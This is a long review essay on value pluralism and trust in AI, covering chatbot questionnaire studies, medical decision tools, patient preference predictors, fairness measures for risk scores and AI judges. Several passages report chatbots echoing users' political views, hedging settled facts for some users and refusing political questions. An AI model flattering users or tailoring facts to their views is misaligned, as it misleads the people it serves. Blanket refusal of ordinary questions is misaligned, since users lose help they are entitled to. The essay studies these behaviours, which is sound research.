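A chatbot can describe a view fairly and still favor a world where no one holds it. Nurit Novis-Deutsch and colleagues at the University of Haifa tested for this in *How much of a pluralist is ChatGPT?* (2026) by giving a questionnaire to four chatbots and 335 people. According to Israel National News, the chatbots were ChatGPT 4o, ChatGPT o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each completed the questionnaire 30 times. All four date from 2024, and their successors may answer differently.

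The questionnaire, *The magic wand survey*, has 12 short stories about pairs of people who disagree. In one, Anne believes murderers deserve the death penalty and Bethany believes nobody should ever be executed. Respondents choose the person they identify with more. They then rate from 1 to 5 whether both opinions could be legitimate and whether they would wave a wand that painlessly made everyone think like the person they chose.

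The four chatbots were more willing than people to accept that both sides of a disagreement could be legitimate. Overall, they were about as willing as people to leave the disagreement alone, but they were notably less willing on some moral issues, including capital punishment. Israel National News reports that most of the chatbots would have turned supporters of the death penalty into opponents, and that they favored Western liberal positions on women's status and religion. Gemini was the most pluralistic and ChatGPT 4o the least.

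A low score on the wand question isn't always a fault. One story contrasts a professional thief with a man who works for his living, and another contrasts a mother who slaps her children with one who never does. Wanting to end theft by magic is not a sign of intolerance. The chatbots also had to identify with one side and were not allowed to explain their choices, so their answers may reveal little about how they would advise a user. Still, the results show that an audit of whether a chatbot acknowledges opposing views can miss a preference for getting rid of them. Nobody has shown whether that preference affects the chatbot's ordinary answers, for example by making its arguments for one side more persuasive.

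### When the chatbot knows what the user thinks

Poole-Dayan and colleagues' questions did not reveal the asker's opinion, but real users often reveal theirs. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found that models cover fewer viewpoints when the user reveals a belief, and that the views covered less are mainly those opposed to it. Their method, PluralEval, starts from about 1,200 Reddit discussions of economics, politics and personal conflicts. It breaks the comments into single claims, groups similar claims into viewpoints, and uses a language model to check which viewpoints appear in a chatbot's answers.

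Giving the models the user's belief also made them less accurate at judging what other people think. In one check on the personal conflicts, GPT-4.1 had to pick the more popular of two opinions. It was right 77.4 percent of the time without the user's belief and 71.2 percent with it. A user who asks what most people would say may therefore get an answer biased towards their own opinion.

The language model that checked the answers agreed with human raters on 80 of 100 test cases, and its errors were mostly too generous. Mundada and colleagues argue that this bias affects all the models alike and so doesn't change the comparisons. A peer reviewer also objected that one of the main experiments counted viewpoints across several answers to the same question, whereas a user normally sees only one answer.

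*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) explains that a model can represent every view somewhere in its output while repeating each user's own opinion back to them. If one cancer patient who favored chemotherapy read only the case for it, and another who opposed it read only the case against, an audit that pooled their answers would find that the model covered both views, though neither patient had seen an opposing argument.

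Longer conversations may make the problem worse. In the preprint *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had a DeepSeek model play users with five political outlooks, from the far left to the populist right. These simulated users discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT-4o and Grok in early 2026, without stating their ideology outright. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. They also tailored recommendations without being asked to. Grok, for example, suggested books by the economist Thomas Piketty only to the most left-wing user. This resembles steerable pluralism, except that the user hasn't chosen the outlook and may not know the system is applying one.

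The researchers think their estimates are upper limits, because the simulated users expressed their politics more clearly than most people do. The simulated users were also told to win the chatbot over, and one measure relied on their own judgment of whether they had succeeded. Someone who asks a sincere question about a treatment or a will puts much less pressure on a chatbot.

ChatGPT mostly kept to settled facts. It almost always answered no when asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, whatever the user's politics. When asked whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election, it gave a flat "no" to centrists and liberals more than 85 percent of the time, but to the populist right-wing user only about 60 to 70 percent of the time. The other replies typically mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigators had found no evidence. If the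 same pattern holds in medicine, a chatbot might give two cancer patients the same survival figures but describe the uncertainty differently to each.

By contrast, a Financial Times analysis found that chatbots nudge users towards moderate views, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. Grok reportedly nudges them to the center-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek to the center-left. The two findings are hard to compare because the tests were so different. A chatbot could also agree with much of what a user says and still steer them towards the center.

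Researchers at MIT collected 16 million chatbot answers about an election and concluded that responding to users may conflict with staying neutral. One of them, Sarah Cen, told Fortune (2025) that chatbots could start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation develop from there. A generic first answer would at least show users some views besides their own. But Bisbee and colleagues found that chatbots' replies became slightly more like the user's statements as a conversation went on, so auditors would need to check the later answers too.

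### Developers' tests and the US neutrality order

AI companies also test their own models. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that in late 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI released studies within weeks of each other that presented their models as free of ideological bias. OpenAI used 500 prompts and argued that the political quizzes common in outside research don't resemble what people ask chatbots. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* agrees about the quizzes but says neither company disclosed enough for outsiders to know how it designed its test or whether a model could be trained to pass it.

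Meta said that Llama 4 should "articulate both sides of a contentious issue" and that it gave strongly slanted answers half as often as Llama 3.3. But in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' audit, Llama 4 scored 0.38 and Llama 3.3 0.40. That small difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that reducing the slant increased the number of viewpoints.

Brookings gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Llama, Gemini, Grok and two made for conservative social networks, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search. Most of the mainstream chatbots leaned left. Grok scored further right on one quiz than in earlier tests, but its result on the other was "establishment liberal", which suggests that quizzes are an unreliable way to certify neutrality. Gemini consistently refused to answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did. Refusing is neutral in a sense, but a refusal contains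 no views, so its coverage is zero, and it would not help a patient make a decision.

The choice of test now has commercial consequences because the US government is a very large customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which seeks to limit federal agencies to buying language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". A federal veterans' hospital would have to consider neutrality when choosing a chatbot, though a private hospital would not.

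The order's idea of neutrality is contested. According to Brookings, the order's broad definition of ideological bias includes concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Many Americans regard these as facts about their society, and some think they affect medical care. A chatbot that avoided these concepts to be "neutral" in the order's sense might gain the trust of some patients and lose that of others. It could also score lower on the OvertonScore by covering fewer viewpoints.

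In late 2025, Brookings knew of no shared industry test for political bias. Poole-Dayan and colleagues have since published their data and their automated method, which Wu and Bodhwani list among the resources for checking coverage. An agency could use them to see whose views a chatbot leaves out, but they don't measure slant, so they couldn't show that the chatbot meets the order's standard.

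## Studies in medicine

In 2019 the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall criticized the values built into IBM's Watson for Oncology. The program read a cancer patient's record and sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended), ranking them by how long patients lived free of disease. McDougall objected that this makes a longer life the goal for every patient, and does so covertly, because the doctor and patient may think the computer has simply worked out the right answer.

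McDougall argues that even if the program only gives advice, which the doctor and patient are free to discuss, the patient's values enter only as a reaction to a list that other values produced. The experiments on moral advice give this argument some support, since people tended to move towards whatever an adviser recommended. McDougall proposed "value-flexible" systems, a form of steerable pluralism, which would find out what matters to each patient before ranking the treatments.

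### How a ranking depends on the patient's values

Suppose chemotherapy would give a cancer patient 20 months on average, with a quality of life of 0.4 (where 1 is full health), and comfort care would give 12 months at 0.8. Let w be the weight, from 0 to 1, that the patient puts on length of life. A simple value-flexible system could score each option as

score = w × (months / 20) + (1 − w) × quality

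| Weight on length of life (w) | Chemotherapy | Comfort care |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

A system that ranks treatments by survival alone sets w, the weight given to survival, to 1 and puts chemotherapy first for everyone. For patients who give survival a weight below 0.5, comfort care should come first, although the medical facts are the same.

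Health economists often multiply time by quality instead of asking the patient for a weight, which gives 8 quality-adjusted months for chemotherapy and 9.6 for comfort care. This is still a value judgment, and it would favor comfort care even for a patient who wants every possible month.

Some wishes can't be expressed as a weight. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes Alice, who prefers a longer life to comfort because she hopes to see the birth of her granddaughter. If the birth is 15 months away, she needs to know her chance of living that long, not her average survival. If chemotherapy is unlikely to keep her alive until then, she may prefer comfort. So even if her doctor knows that a system maximizes life-years and that Alice wants to live longer, the doctor can't tell whether its recommendation suits her without knowing the reasons for it. A value-flexible system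 would therefore have to ask questions and explain its recommendations, which is harder than adding a slider to set weights.

### The fear of being treated as an average patient

Many patients suspect that a machine would overlook what is particular about them. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, called this worry "uniqueness neglect". In their experiments, people were less likely to use healthcare from a machine than from a human, and would pay less for it. Resistance was stronger among people who thought of themselves as more unique. It disappeared when the care was described as personalized, when it was for somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision.

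Uniqueness neglect covers two fears. A patient may doubt the machine's competence, expecting it to miss an unusual symptom, or may expect it to ignore what they want from treatment, which is closer to McDougall's complaint. A value-flexible system would address only the second fear.

Accuracy can outweigh people's resistance to medical AI without removing it. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, re-examined three of the experiments, on skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery. Participants had rated their preference between two providers from 1 to 7, with 4 as indifference. When the AI was more accurate than the human, average ratings ranged from 4.64 to 5.97, in favor of the AI. Participants preferred the human by a wider margin when the human was more accurate. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance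 to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that resistance is one consideration among several, which seems right and leaves little to dispute.

Giving patients the answer they want may not remove their distrust of AI. *Drivers and social implications of Artificial Intelligence adoption in healthcare* cites a study in which people trusted an AI less than a doctor, even when the AI suggested the treatment they wanted and performed as well as the doctor.

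In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge ran five experiments with 2,699 people and found that participants resisted medical AI partly because they overestimated how well they understood doctors' decisions. Patients may understand a doctor's reasoning only slightly better than an AI program's.

### Health advice in the age of chatbots

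These experiments predate the spread of chatbots, which about a third of Americans now use for health. Trust remains limited despite this wide use. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), an Australian survey, 32.0 percent of participants reported low trust in health AI, 16.4 percent reported high trust, and the rest fell in between. Participants' explanations suggested that their trust depended on more than the technology itself.

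*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) found that some respondents were inclined to trust either AI or humans regardless of the information or its source. Respondents also trusted AI more because of its objective tone. But tone is a poor guide to whether an answer is even-handed, since people have also called flattering chatbots "objective".

Evidence is mixed on whether involving a doctor makes people trust medical AI more. *Patient perceptions of artificial intelligence integration in dermatology* describes research by Reis and colleagues in which people trusted identical medical advice less when they thought it came from AI, even AI working with a doctor. This conflicts with Longoni's finding that resistance disappears when AI only supports a human. Even so, members of patient advisory councils in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence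 transparency and agency* agreed that AI has a role in healthcare (4.29 out of 5) but strongly rejected letting it make treatment decisions on its own (1.38). That study had only 21 participants, nearly all white and most with degrees.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) cites interviews in which some patients trusted a health system's chatbot more because it was convenient and didn't judge them, particularly patients from groups with historical reasons to distrust healthcare. Patients who expect a doctor to disapprove of them refusing treatment on religious grounds might also trust a chatbot more.

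Medical successes can raise trust in AI but provide little evidence of whether people trust its values. According to Scribner, one of the most effective examples in Morning Consult's September poll was a system at Johns Hopkins that cut deaths from sepsis by about 20 percent. Almost everyone wants sepsis caught early, whereas cancer patients disagree about the purpose of treatment.

### Whether asking about values increases uptake

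Very few experiments vary whether a medical AI takes account of patients' values. The closest is *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 2,675 Americans in early 2021. Respondents imagined they might have leukemia or sleep apnea and chose between a specialist doctor and a clinic where AI made the diagnosis. The researchers randomly varied eight details of the story. In one version, clinic staff would "carefully listen to understand your lifestyle, preferences, values, and goals", and a trained counselor would interview the patient for 45 minutes.

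Overall, 47 percent chose the AI clinic. The table gives the odds ratio for four of the details and how each would change a patient's 47 percent chance of choosing AI.

| What respondents read | Odds ratio | Chance of choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Studies show that the AI is more accurate than specialists | 1.48 | 57% |
| Staff will ask about the patient's values and goals | 1.27 | 53% |
| The patient's own doctor usually recommends the AI clinic | 1.25 | 53% |
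| The AI will tailor its plan using 36 measurements | 1.11 | 50% (could be chance) |

Asking about values therefore seems to help by about six percentage points. Tailoring the plan to the patient's measurements had no clear effect, which is surprising given Longoni's results for personalized care. But the difference between the two ratios could be due to chance.

The result is weaker evidence for value-flexible AI than it appears. A human did the listening, so respondents may have liked the prospect of 45 minutes with a sympathetic person, and nothing in the story indicated that the AI would use what the counselor learned. The outcome was also an imagined choice of clinic, which measures willingness to use the AI rather than trust in it.

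Respondents who considered religion important had 36 percent lower odds of choosing AI, after adjustment for politics, education and other traits. In earlier interviews with 24 patients, several mentioned God as important to their medical decisions, and some suggested that God would work through human doctors. If this belief explains the lower odds, an AI that asked about patients' faith might do little to persuade them, because they would still object to using a machine. Others may simply worry that a secular company's product would disregard their beliefs, and asking about those beliefs could reassure them. Researchers could test these explanations by giving religious and secular patients the same AI, with and without questions about their beliefs, and comparing how often they follow its advice.

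### Predicting what an incapacitated patient would want

When a patient is unconscious and can't answer questions about values, doctors usually turn to relatives, who are supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports that in studies using hypothetical cases, relatives correctly predicted whether a loved one would accept a treatment 54 to 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

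Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about the treatments they would want in various conditions, then fit a statistical model that links their answers to traits such as age, education and religion. If a 70-year-old Catholic were unconscious, the model would estimate how likely someone of that age and religion is to want a ventilator.

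The obvious objection, which *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* sets out, is that a decision should reflect the patient's own values, not those of demographically similar people. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) therefore suggested a personalized predictor in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. Developers would further train a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, health records and questionnaire answers. Relatives and doctors could then ask it what the patient would want.

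Earp's team had not finished a prototype by April 2026, when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues answered their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). They cite a related tool, built with other machine-learning methods, that predicted preferences with up to 70.6 percent accuracy, only slightly above the best figure for relatives.

They also cite AI agents built from two-hour interviews, and suggest that 85 percent accuracy would be much better than most relatives manage. But that 85 percent is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80 percent of their answers, such an agent would match 68 percent of their answers (0.85 × 80). The questions also weren't about treatment.

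#### What patients and relatives think

In the largest survey of patients, nearly 80 percent wanted a patient preference predictor used if it made their relatives' predictions more accurate. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for an incapacitated adult. Twenty-one supported using one on the same condition. The other five said they wouldn't use a predictor because they decided based on what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen.

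Relatives wanted the final say over how to use a predictor, but most patients want it used even if their relatives object. Some relatives also feared that predictors would be biased against minority groups or that hospitals would use them to deny expensive care. A more accurate predictor wouldn't settle these fears, because they concern moral trust, and largely trust in the hospital.

#### Objections to personalized predictors

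For people with unusual values, the most important objection is that a language model may fall back on the views most common in its original training data. It could attribute the majority's wishes to a patient from a small religious group. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that depends on how developers train the model, and want to "build them and find out". That is fair, but average accuracy could hide the problem, so a test would need to report results separately for patients whose wishes differ from the majority's.

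Critics also doubt that emails and social media posts reveal what people want, since people write them partly to impress others. Earp and colleagues would let patients choose which data to include, and note that people may also tell a doctor what sounds respectable. People also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. This makes prediction hard for relatives as well as machines, so it is a reason for caution about both.

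Relatives might feel unable to contradict a computer's prediction that their mother would refuse treatment. Earp and colleagues reply that using the predictor would generally be optional, that humans would remain responsible, and that a disagreement could prompt relatives to ask whether they are following the patient's wishes or their own. This reply helps relatives who decline to use the tool, but does less for those who have already seen its prediction.

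Another dispute is over what to predict. Earp and colleagues say the aim is to predict what fits the patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen otherwise. For example, doctors shouldn't withhold a drip just because the patient had a morbid fear of needles. That example is plausible, but someone has to decide which refusals come from fear and which from conviction, and a secular developer might classify a religious refusal differently from the patient's own congregation. Predictions of deeper values are also harder to test, because researchers generally check predictions against the choices people state.

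### Measuring the values in medical answers

Several benchmarks test whether AI's medical answers reflect more than one set of values. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tests all three forms of pluralism, using 13,601 health situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions collected from polls, surveys and moral dilemmas. For Overton pluralism, each situation comes with a list of relevant values. Abstaining from vaccination, for instance, involves health, autonomy and a duty to protect others. A language model checks how many of these values an answer covers.

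In their usual versions, the eight models, all now old, covered between 19 and 39 percent of the values. Telling them to be pluralistic raised coverage for seven of the eight and worked better than a more elaborate method in which several specialized models contributed to the answer.

High coverage doesn't always make an answer better. One situation in the data is donating one's only kidney. Shetty and colleagues count an answer that mentions cultural and religious beliefs as more representative than one that mostly recommends medical advice, but the donor would be left with no kidneys, which matters far more than the range of opinion. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) tested a newer method on the same data with the same kind of coverage score, so its results have the same weakness, although it added human ratings.

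#### Inferring values from decisions

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, measured what models recommend rather than what they mention. They wrote 50 cases with AI help, and doctors reviewed them. Each case offers two medically reasonable options that conflict over four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods).

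Each option scores +1 for a value it promotes, −1 for one it violates and 0 otherwise. Let Δ be the first option's score minus the second's. If keeping a psychiatric patient in hospital by force violates autonomy and discharge promotes it, Δ for autonomy is −1 − 1 = −2. The researchers then find the weights w that best fit

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄

where p is how often the decision-maker picks the first option and the numbers 1 to 4 stand for the four values. Finally, they convert the weights into shares that add up to 100 percent.

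Twelve models answered each of the 50 cases ten times, and 25 American doctors answered once. In 24 cases, no more than 70 percent of the doctors chose the same option. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82 percent of cases. The priorities of eight models fell within the doctors' range. The other four, GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, gave autonomy a weight of 6 to 13 percent, compared with 44 percent for the doctors as a group. These weights are rough, because the top value changed for half the models when other doctors rescored the options.

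The models did discuss both sides. On average, their answers mentioned 86 percent of the values at stake, counting each side equally. This is far higher than the coverage in *VITAL* or the OvertonScore, but the test is easier because it has only four broad values and counts any mention as coverage. A patient would typically read a fair account of the dilemma, followed by the same recommendation that nearly every other patient gets. This worries Chandak and colleagues because patients can ask another doctor for a second opinion, whereas a hospital may offer only one model.

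The researchers also tested whether models respond to a change in values. Rewording a case changed the recommendation less than 9 percent of the time, while reversing its value-laden content changed it 23 percent of the time. They see the second figure as evidence that models respond to values, but it seems low for McDougall's purposes. The cases were designed so that either option is reasonable, so reversing what is at stake would ideally change the advice more than a quarter of the time.

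Models' priorities looked different in another test, *PrinciplismQA* (2025). Most models did best on autonomy and justice and worst on beneficence, often putting the patient's choice or fairness ahead of the best medical outcome. The two studies used different models and tasks, and a model that handles questions about autonomy well may still recommend against the patient's wishes.

In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), models favored equal distribution of resources over benefit to the patient, but they chose autonomy and beneficence more often when the decision-maker was an individual or a medical team than when it was a committee. People make a similar distinction between a personal assistant and a government adviser. But a hospital could change the values in its chatbot's advice, perhaps without noticing, by changing how it describes the decision-maker.

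### Doctors' trust

A hospital's AI may reach few patients if doctors won't use it. Nearly all patients in Robertson's interviews said they would rely heavily on their doctor's guidance about whether to use AI, and the survey experiment found that a doctor's recommendation increased uptake. Adoption therefore depends on clinicians' trust as well as patients' approval.

*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a German survey, asked anesthesiologists and internists to imagine a hospital program that predicts what incapacitated patients would want. Earp and colleagues report that the doctors were hesitant overall. They worried that the AI couldn't provide reasons for its predictions and that care would become less individual. The second worry resembles patients' concern about uniqueness neglect. But the doctors also expected such programs to save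 time and reduce bias.

Better explanations might increase trust in medical AI. In *How Can Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Trust and Transparency* (2026), young medical workers who knew more about explainable AI were more likely to trust AI-assisted decisions (correlation 0.48). The reported statistics imply only about 30 participants, all from one institution. Those who already trusted AI may also have taken more interest in how it works.

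*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* reviewed 26 studies of the AI system Watson for Oncology and found that the system's recommendations matched those of clinical teams in anywhere from 23 to 96 percent of cases. Agreement was generally lower in hospitals that lacked the recommended treatments, and for older patients and those with advanced disease, for whom the choice between a longer life and a more comfortable one is often hardest. A team that rejects chemotherapy for a frail patient may doubt the system's survival estimate, or it may accept the estimate and think the patient would rather be at home. Better data would resolve only the first kind of disagreement, but agreement rates don't distinguish between the two.

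## Studies in law

A hospital can advise two cancer patients differently because they want different things, but people expect a court to hold every defendant to the same rules. A steerable system can't help much when people disagree about which rules are fair, since the court still has to choose one set for everybody.

### Why a risk score can't satisfy every measure of fairness

COMPAS is a program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared its scores in one Florida county with what defendants went on to do. According to *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), the program had labeled 44.9 percent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5 percent of the white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be right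 for both groups, which was also true.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings go together. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend, the miss rate is the share of reoffenders the tool fails to flag, and the false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders it flags wrongly. Then

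false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

This follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any tool. Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50 and 30 percent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 500 | 300 |
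| People it flags wrongly | 150 | 90 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

A law-abiding member of group A is more than twice as likely as one of group B to be labelled high-risk, although the label is equally reliable in both groups. If group B's false positive rate were also 30 percent, with the same miss rate, the tool would wrongly flag 210 of its members, and the label would be right only half the time. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

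In the Florida data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had the same precision and miss rate for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders. The reoffending rates are open to dispute because the data record arrests rather than crimes, and police may arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct.

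### The moral views behind the measures

Chouldechova and *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) define the main fairness measures statistically. Each measure can also reflect a moral view, though the pairings in the last column are interpretations.

| Measure | What must be equal across groups | Moral view it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration or predictive parity | The risk that a given score or label stands for | Courts should treat people who pose the same risk alike |
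| Equal false positive rates | The chance that a non-reoffender gets a high-risk label | Innocent people should not bear more suspicion because of their group |
| Equal miss rates | The chance that a reoffender gets a low-risk label | No group should get more undeserved leniency |
| Demographic parity | The share of people with a high-risk label | Groups should share the burden of detention equally, especially if past injustice shaped the data |

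A utilitarian who wants to prevent the most crime with the fewest detentions will probably want calibrated scores and one cutoff for everybody. Someone who thinks wrongful detention violates a right may care more about false positives. But a defendant could equally claim a right to the same cutoff as everyone else, so an appeal to rights could support either approach.

*Fairness in machine learning* argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One reason to agree is that the rate can change even if a court treats everyone as it did before. If police began arresting many low-risk people from one group, those people would get low risk scores and the group's false positive rate would fall, but its other members would be no better off.

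*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applies demographic parity and equal error rates to criminal justice and argues that people exaggerate the drawbacks of such fairness. Smaller drawbacks would make either measure easier to adopt, but a court would still have to choose between them.

### Which measures lay people prefer

Lay people seem to like demographic parity, though Chouldechova finds it hard to justify for predicting reoffending. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), researchers inferred which fairness measure best matched each participant's choices, and demographic parity was the most common match. When they removed it from the candidates, participants were harder to match to any measure.

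People's preferences also depend on why they think groups differ. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about a tool that detects cancer in patients of two races. Participants favored equal accuracy when they had no information about the groups, or when separate models for each group did equally well. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants often thought it fairer for the final tool to keep the difference, but they were less accepting of it if it seemed to come from unbalanced data. The researchers recruited partly through an engineering department and data science groups, so the participants probably knew more about such tools than most defendants do.

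In a loan scenario in *EARN Fairness* (2024), some people wanted to check fairness only among qualified applicants, and one dismissed "fairness among bad people". Others objected that checking only qualified applicants leaves people out. A similar split in a criminal court would divide those who care only about errors that hurt innocent people from those who think the guilty are also owed equal treatment.

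People agree more about open favoritism. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) asked people to rate algorithms that help decide on bail. The type of algorithm was associated with about 17 percent of the variation in trust, and political leaning with about 2 percent. People rated the "affirmative" algorithm, designed to help a disadvantaged group, well below the fair one. So a court that corrected for past injustice by treating groups differently might lose trust, even among people who want equal detention rates.

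### Why being heard matters

People who can't agree on a fair result may still agree on a fair process. The psychologist Tom Tyler and others have found that litigants who think a court treated them fairly are more likely to recognize its authority and accept its ruling. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) review this research in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* and identify having a voice and getting reasons as two things that make a process seem fair.

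A hearing gives people a chance to influence the decision. It also shows that the court regards them as members of the community with a point of view, which is why they may call a process fair even when their words had little effect, as long as they feel that somebody listened. The judge's reasons for the decision matter most to the losers, who want to know that the judge considered their side.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that the essence of a trial is the chance to present evidence and arguments for a decision in one's favor. If a program deciding a case can't respond to arguments, presenting them to it may be pointless.

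### The robot court experiments

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested this on 1,710 Americans in September 2020. Each read a story in which John Smith was denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drug charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether the decision-maker was a person or an algorithm, whether John had a hearing and whether outsiders could follow how the decision was made. They described both the person and the algorithm as highly competent. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the procedure was fair. A second experiment, with 5,086 people in March 2021, used only the bail story.

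| Change to the story | Effect in the first experiment | Effect in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a person | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The decision is interpretable | +0.31 | +0.30 |

Participants rated an AI judge as fairer when it held a hearing. In the second experiment, a hearing and an interpretable decision together raised ratings by about as much as the gap between human and AI judges. An AI judge that offered both would therefore seem roughly as fair as a human judge who offered neither. But the two features raised ratings of human judges at least as much, so they narrow the gap only where human courts don't provide them. That may be the case for small claims that a judge decides on paper, but it is less likely for a manslaughter sentence.

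Surprisingly, the gap was not clearly larger for manslaughter than for the camera, even though sentencing involves moral judgment and a refund mostly doesn't. The researchers also estimated what explained the gap in the bail story. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 percent of it and beliefs about thoroughness for 27 percent, compared with 12 percent for whether the judge understood John's perspective and 2 percent for whether John felt he had a voice. If these estimates are right, most of the explained gap concerns performance trust, and a good record might close much of it. But the estimates depend on strong assumptions that the researchers couldn't test, and some people may call machine judges inaccurate because they dislike them.

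None of the stories varied the judge's values. Participants learned which factors the law considers, such as the risk that John would flee, but not how the judge weighed that risk against the harm of jailing an innocent man. The experiments therefore can't show whether people would trust an AI judge more if it shared their view of punishment.

### Adding a human reviewer

Most courts that use AI have a person make the final decision. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two further experiments, with 7,651 participants, that compared a human judge, an algorithm and a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. The fairness gap reappeared when the algorithm decided alone and disappeared when a human reviewed its recommendation. Brief review closed the gap as well as thorough review did. The researchers warn of "human-washing",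 in which a token reviewer makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

The reassurance was complete among white and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. Hermstrüwer (2026), in a talk titled *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, adds that Black participants rated the mixed procedure as less fair than white participants did.

An earlier American study seems to conflict with this. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), Kim and Peng found in 2024 that people generally preferred human judges, but that racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. Both results would make sense if some people from minorities distrust human judges and so would not be reassured much by a human reviewer, though neither study establishes this.

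European evidence also suggests reluctance. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, cite representative surveys showing that people in Germany and the Netherlands considered AI in the legal system especially risky and seldom approved of it. Germans who rated 71 uses of AI saw deciding legal cases as high in risk and low in benefit. Henning and Langenbach's *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* (2026) found a similar fairness gap for public decisions such as university admissions, but people saw the decisions as fairer when the reasons given were specific to the person.

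### Legal advice from chatbots

People who distrust AI judges may still take legal advice from AI. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) compared answers from ChatGPT-4o and three British lawyers to 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. UK participants rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Experiment | Chatbot's advice | Lawyers' advice |
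|---|---|---|
| Source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Source hidden, repeated (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When people didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on the chatbot's advice, a small difference that appeared twice. There was no clear difference when they knew the source. In a third experiment, 110 people could tell the two sources apart better than chance, so the preference doesn't depend on the texts being indistinguishable.

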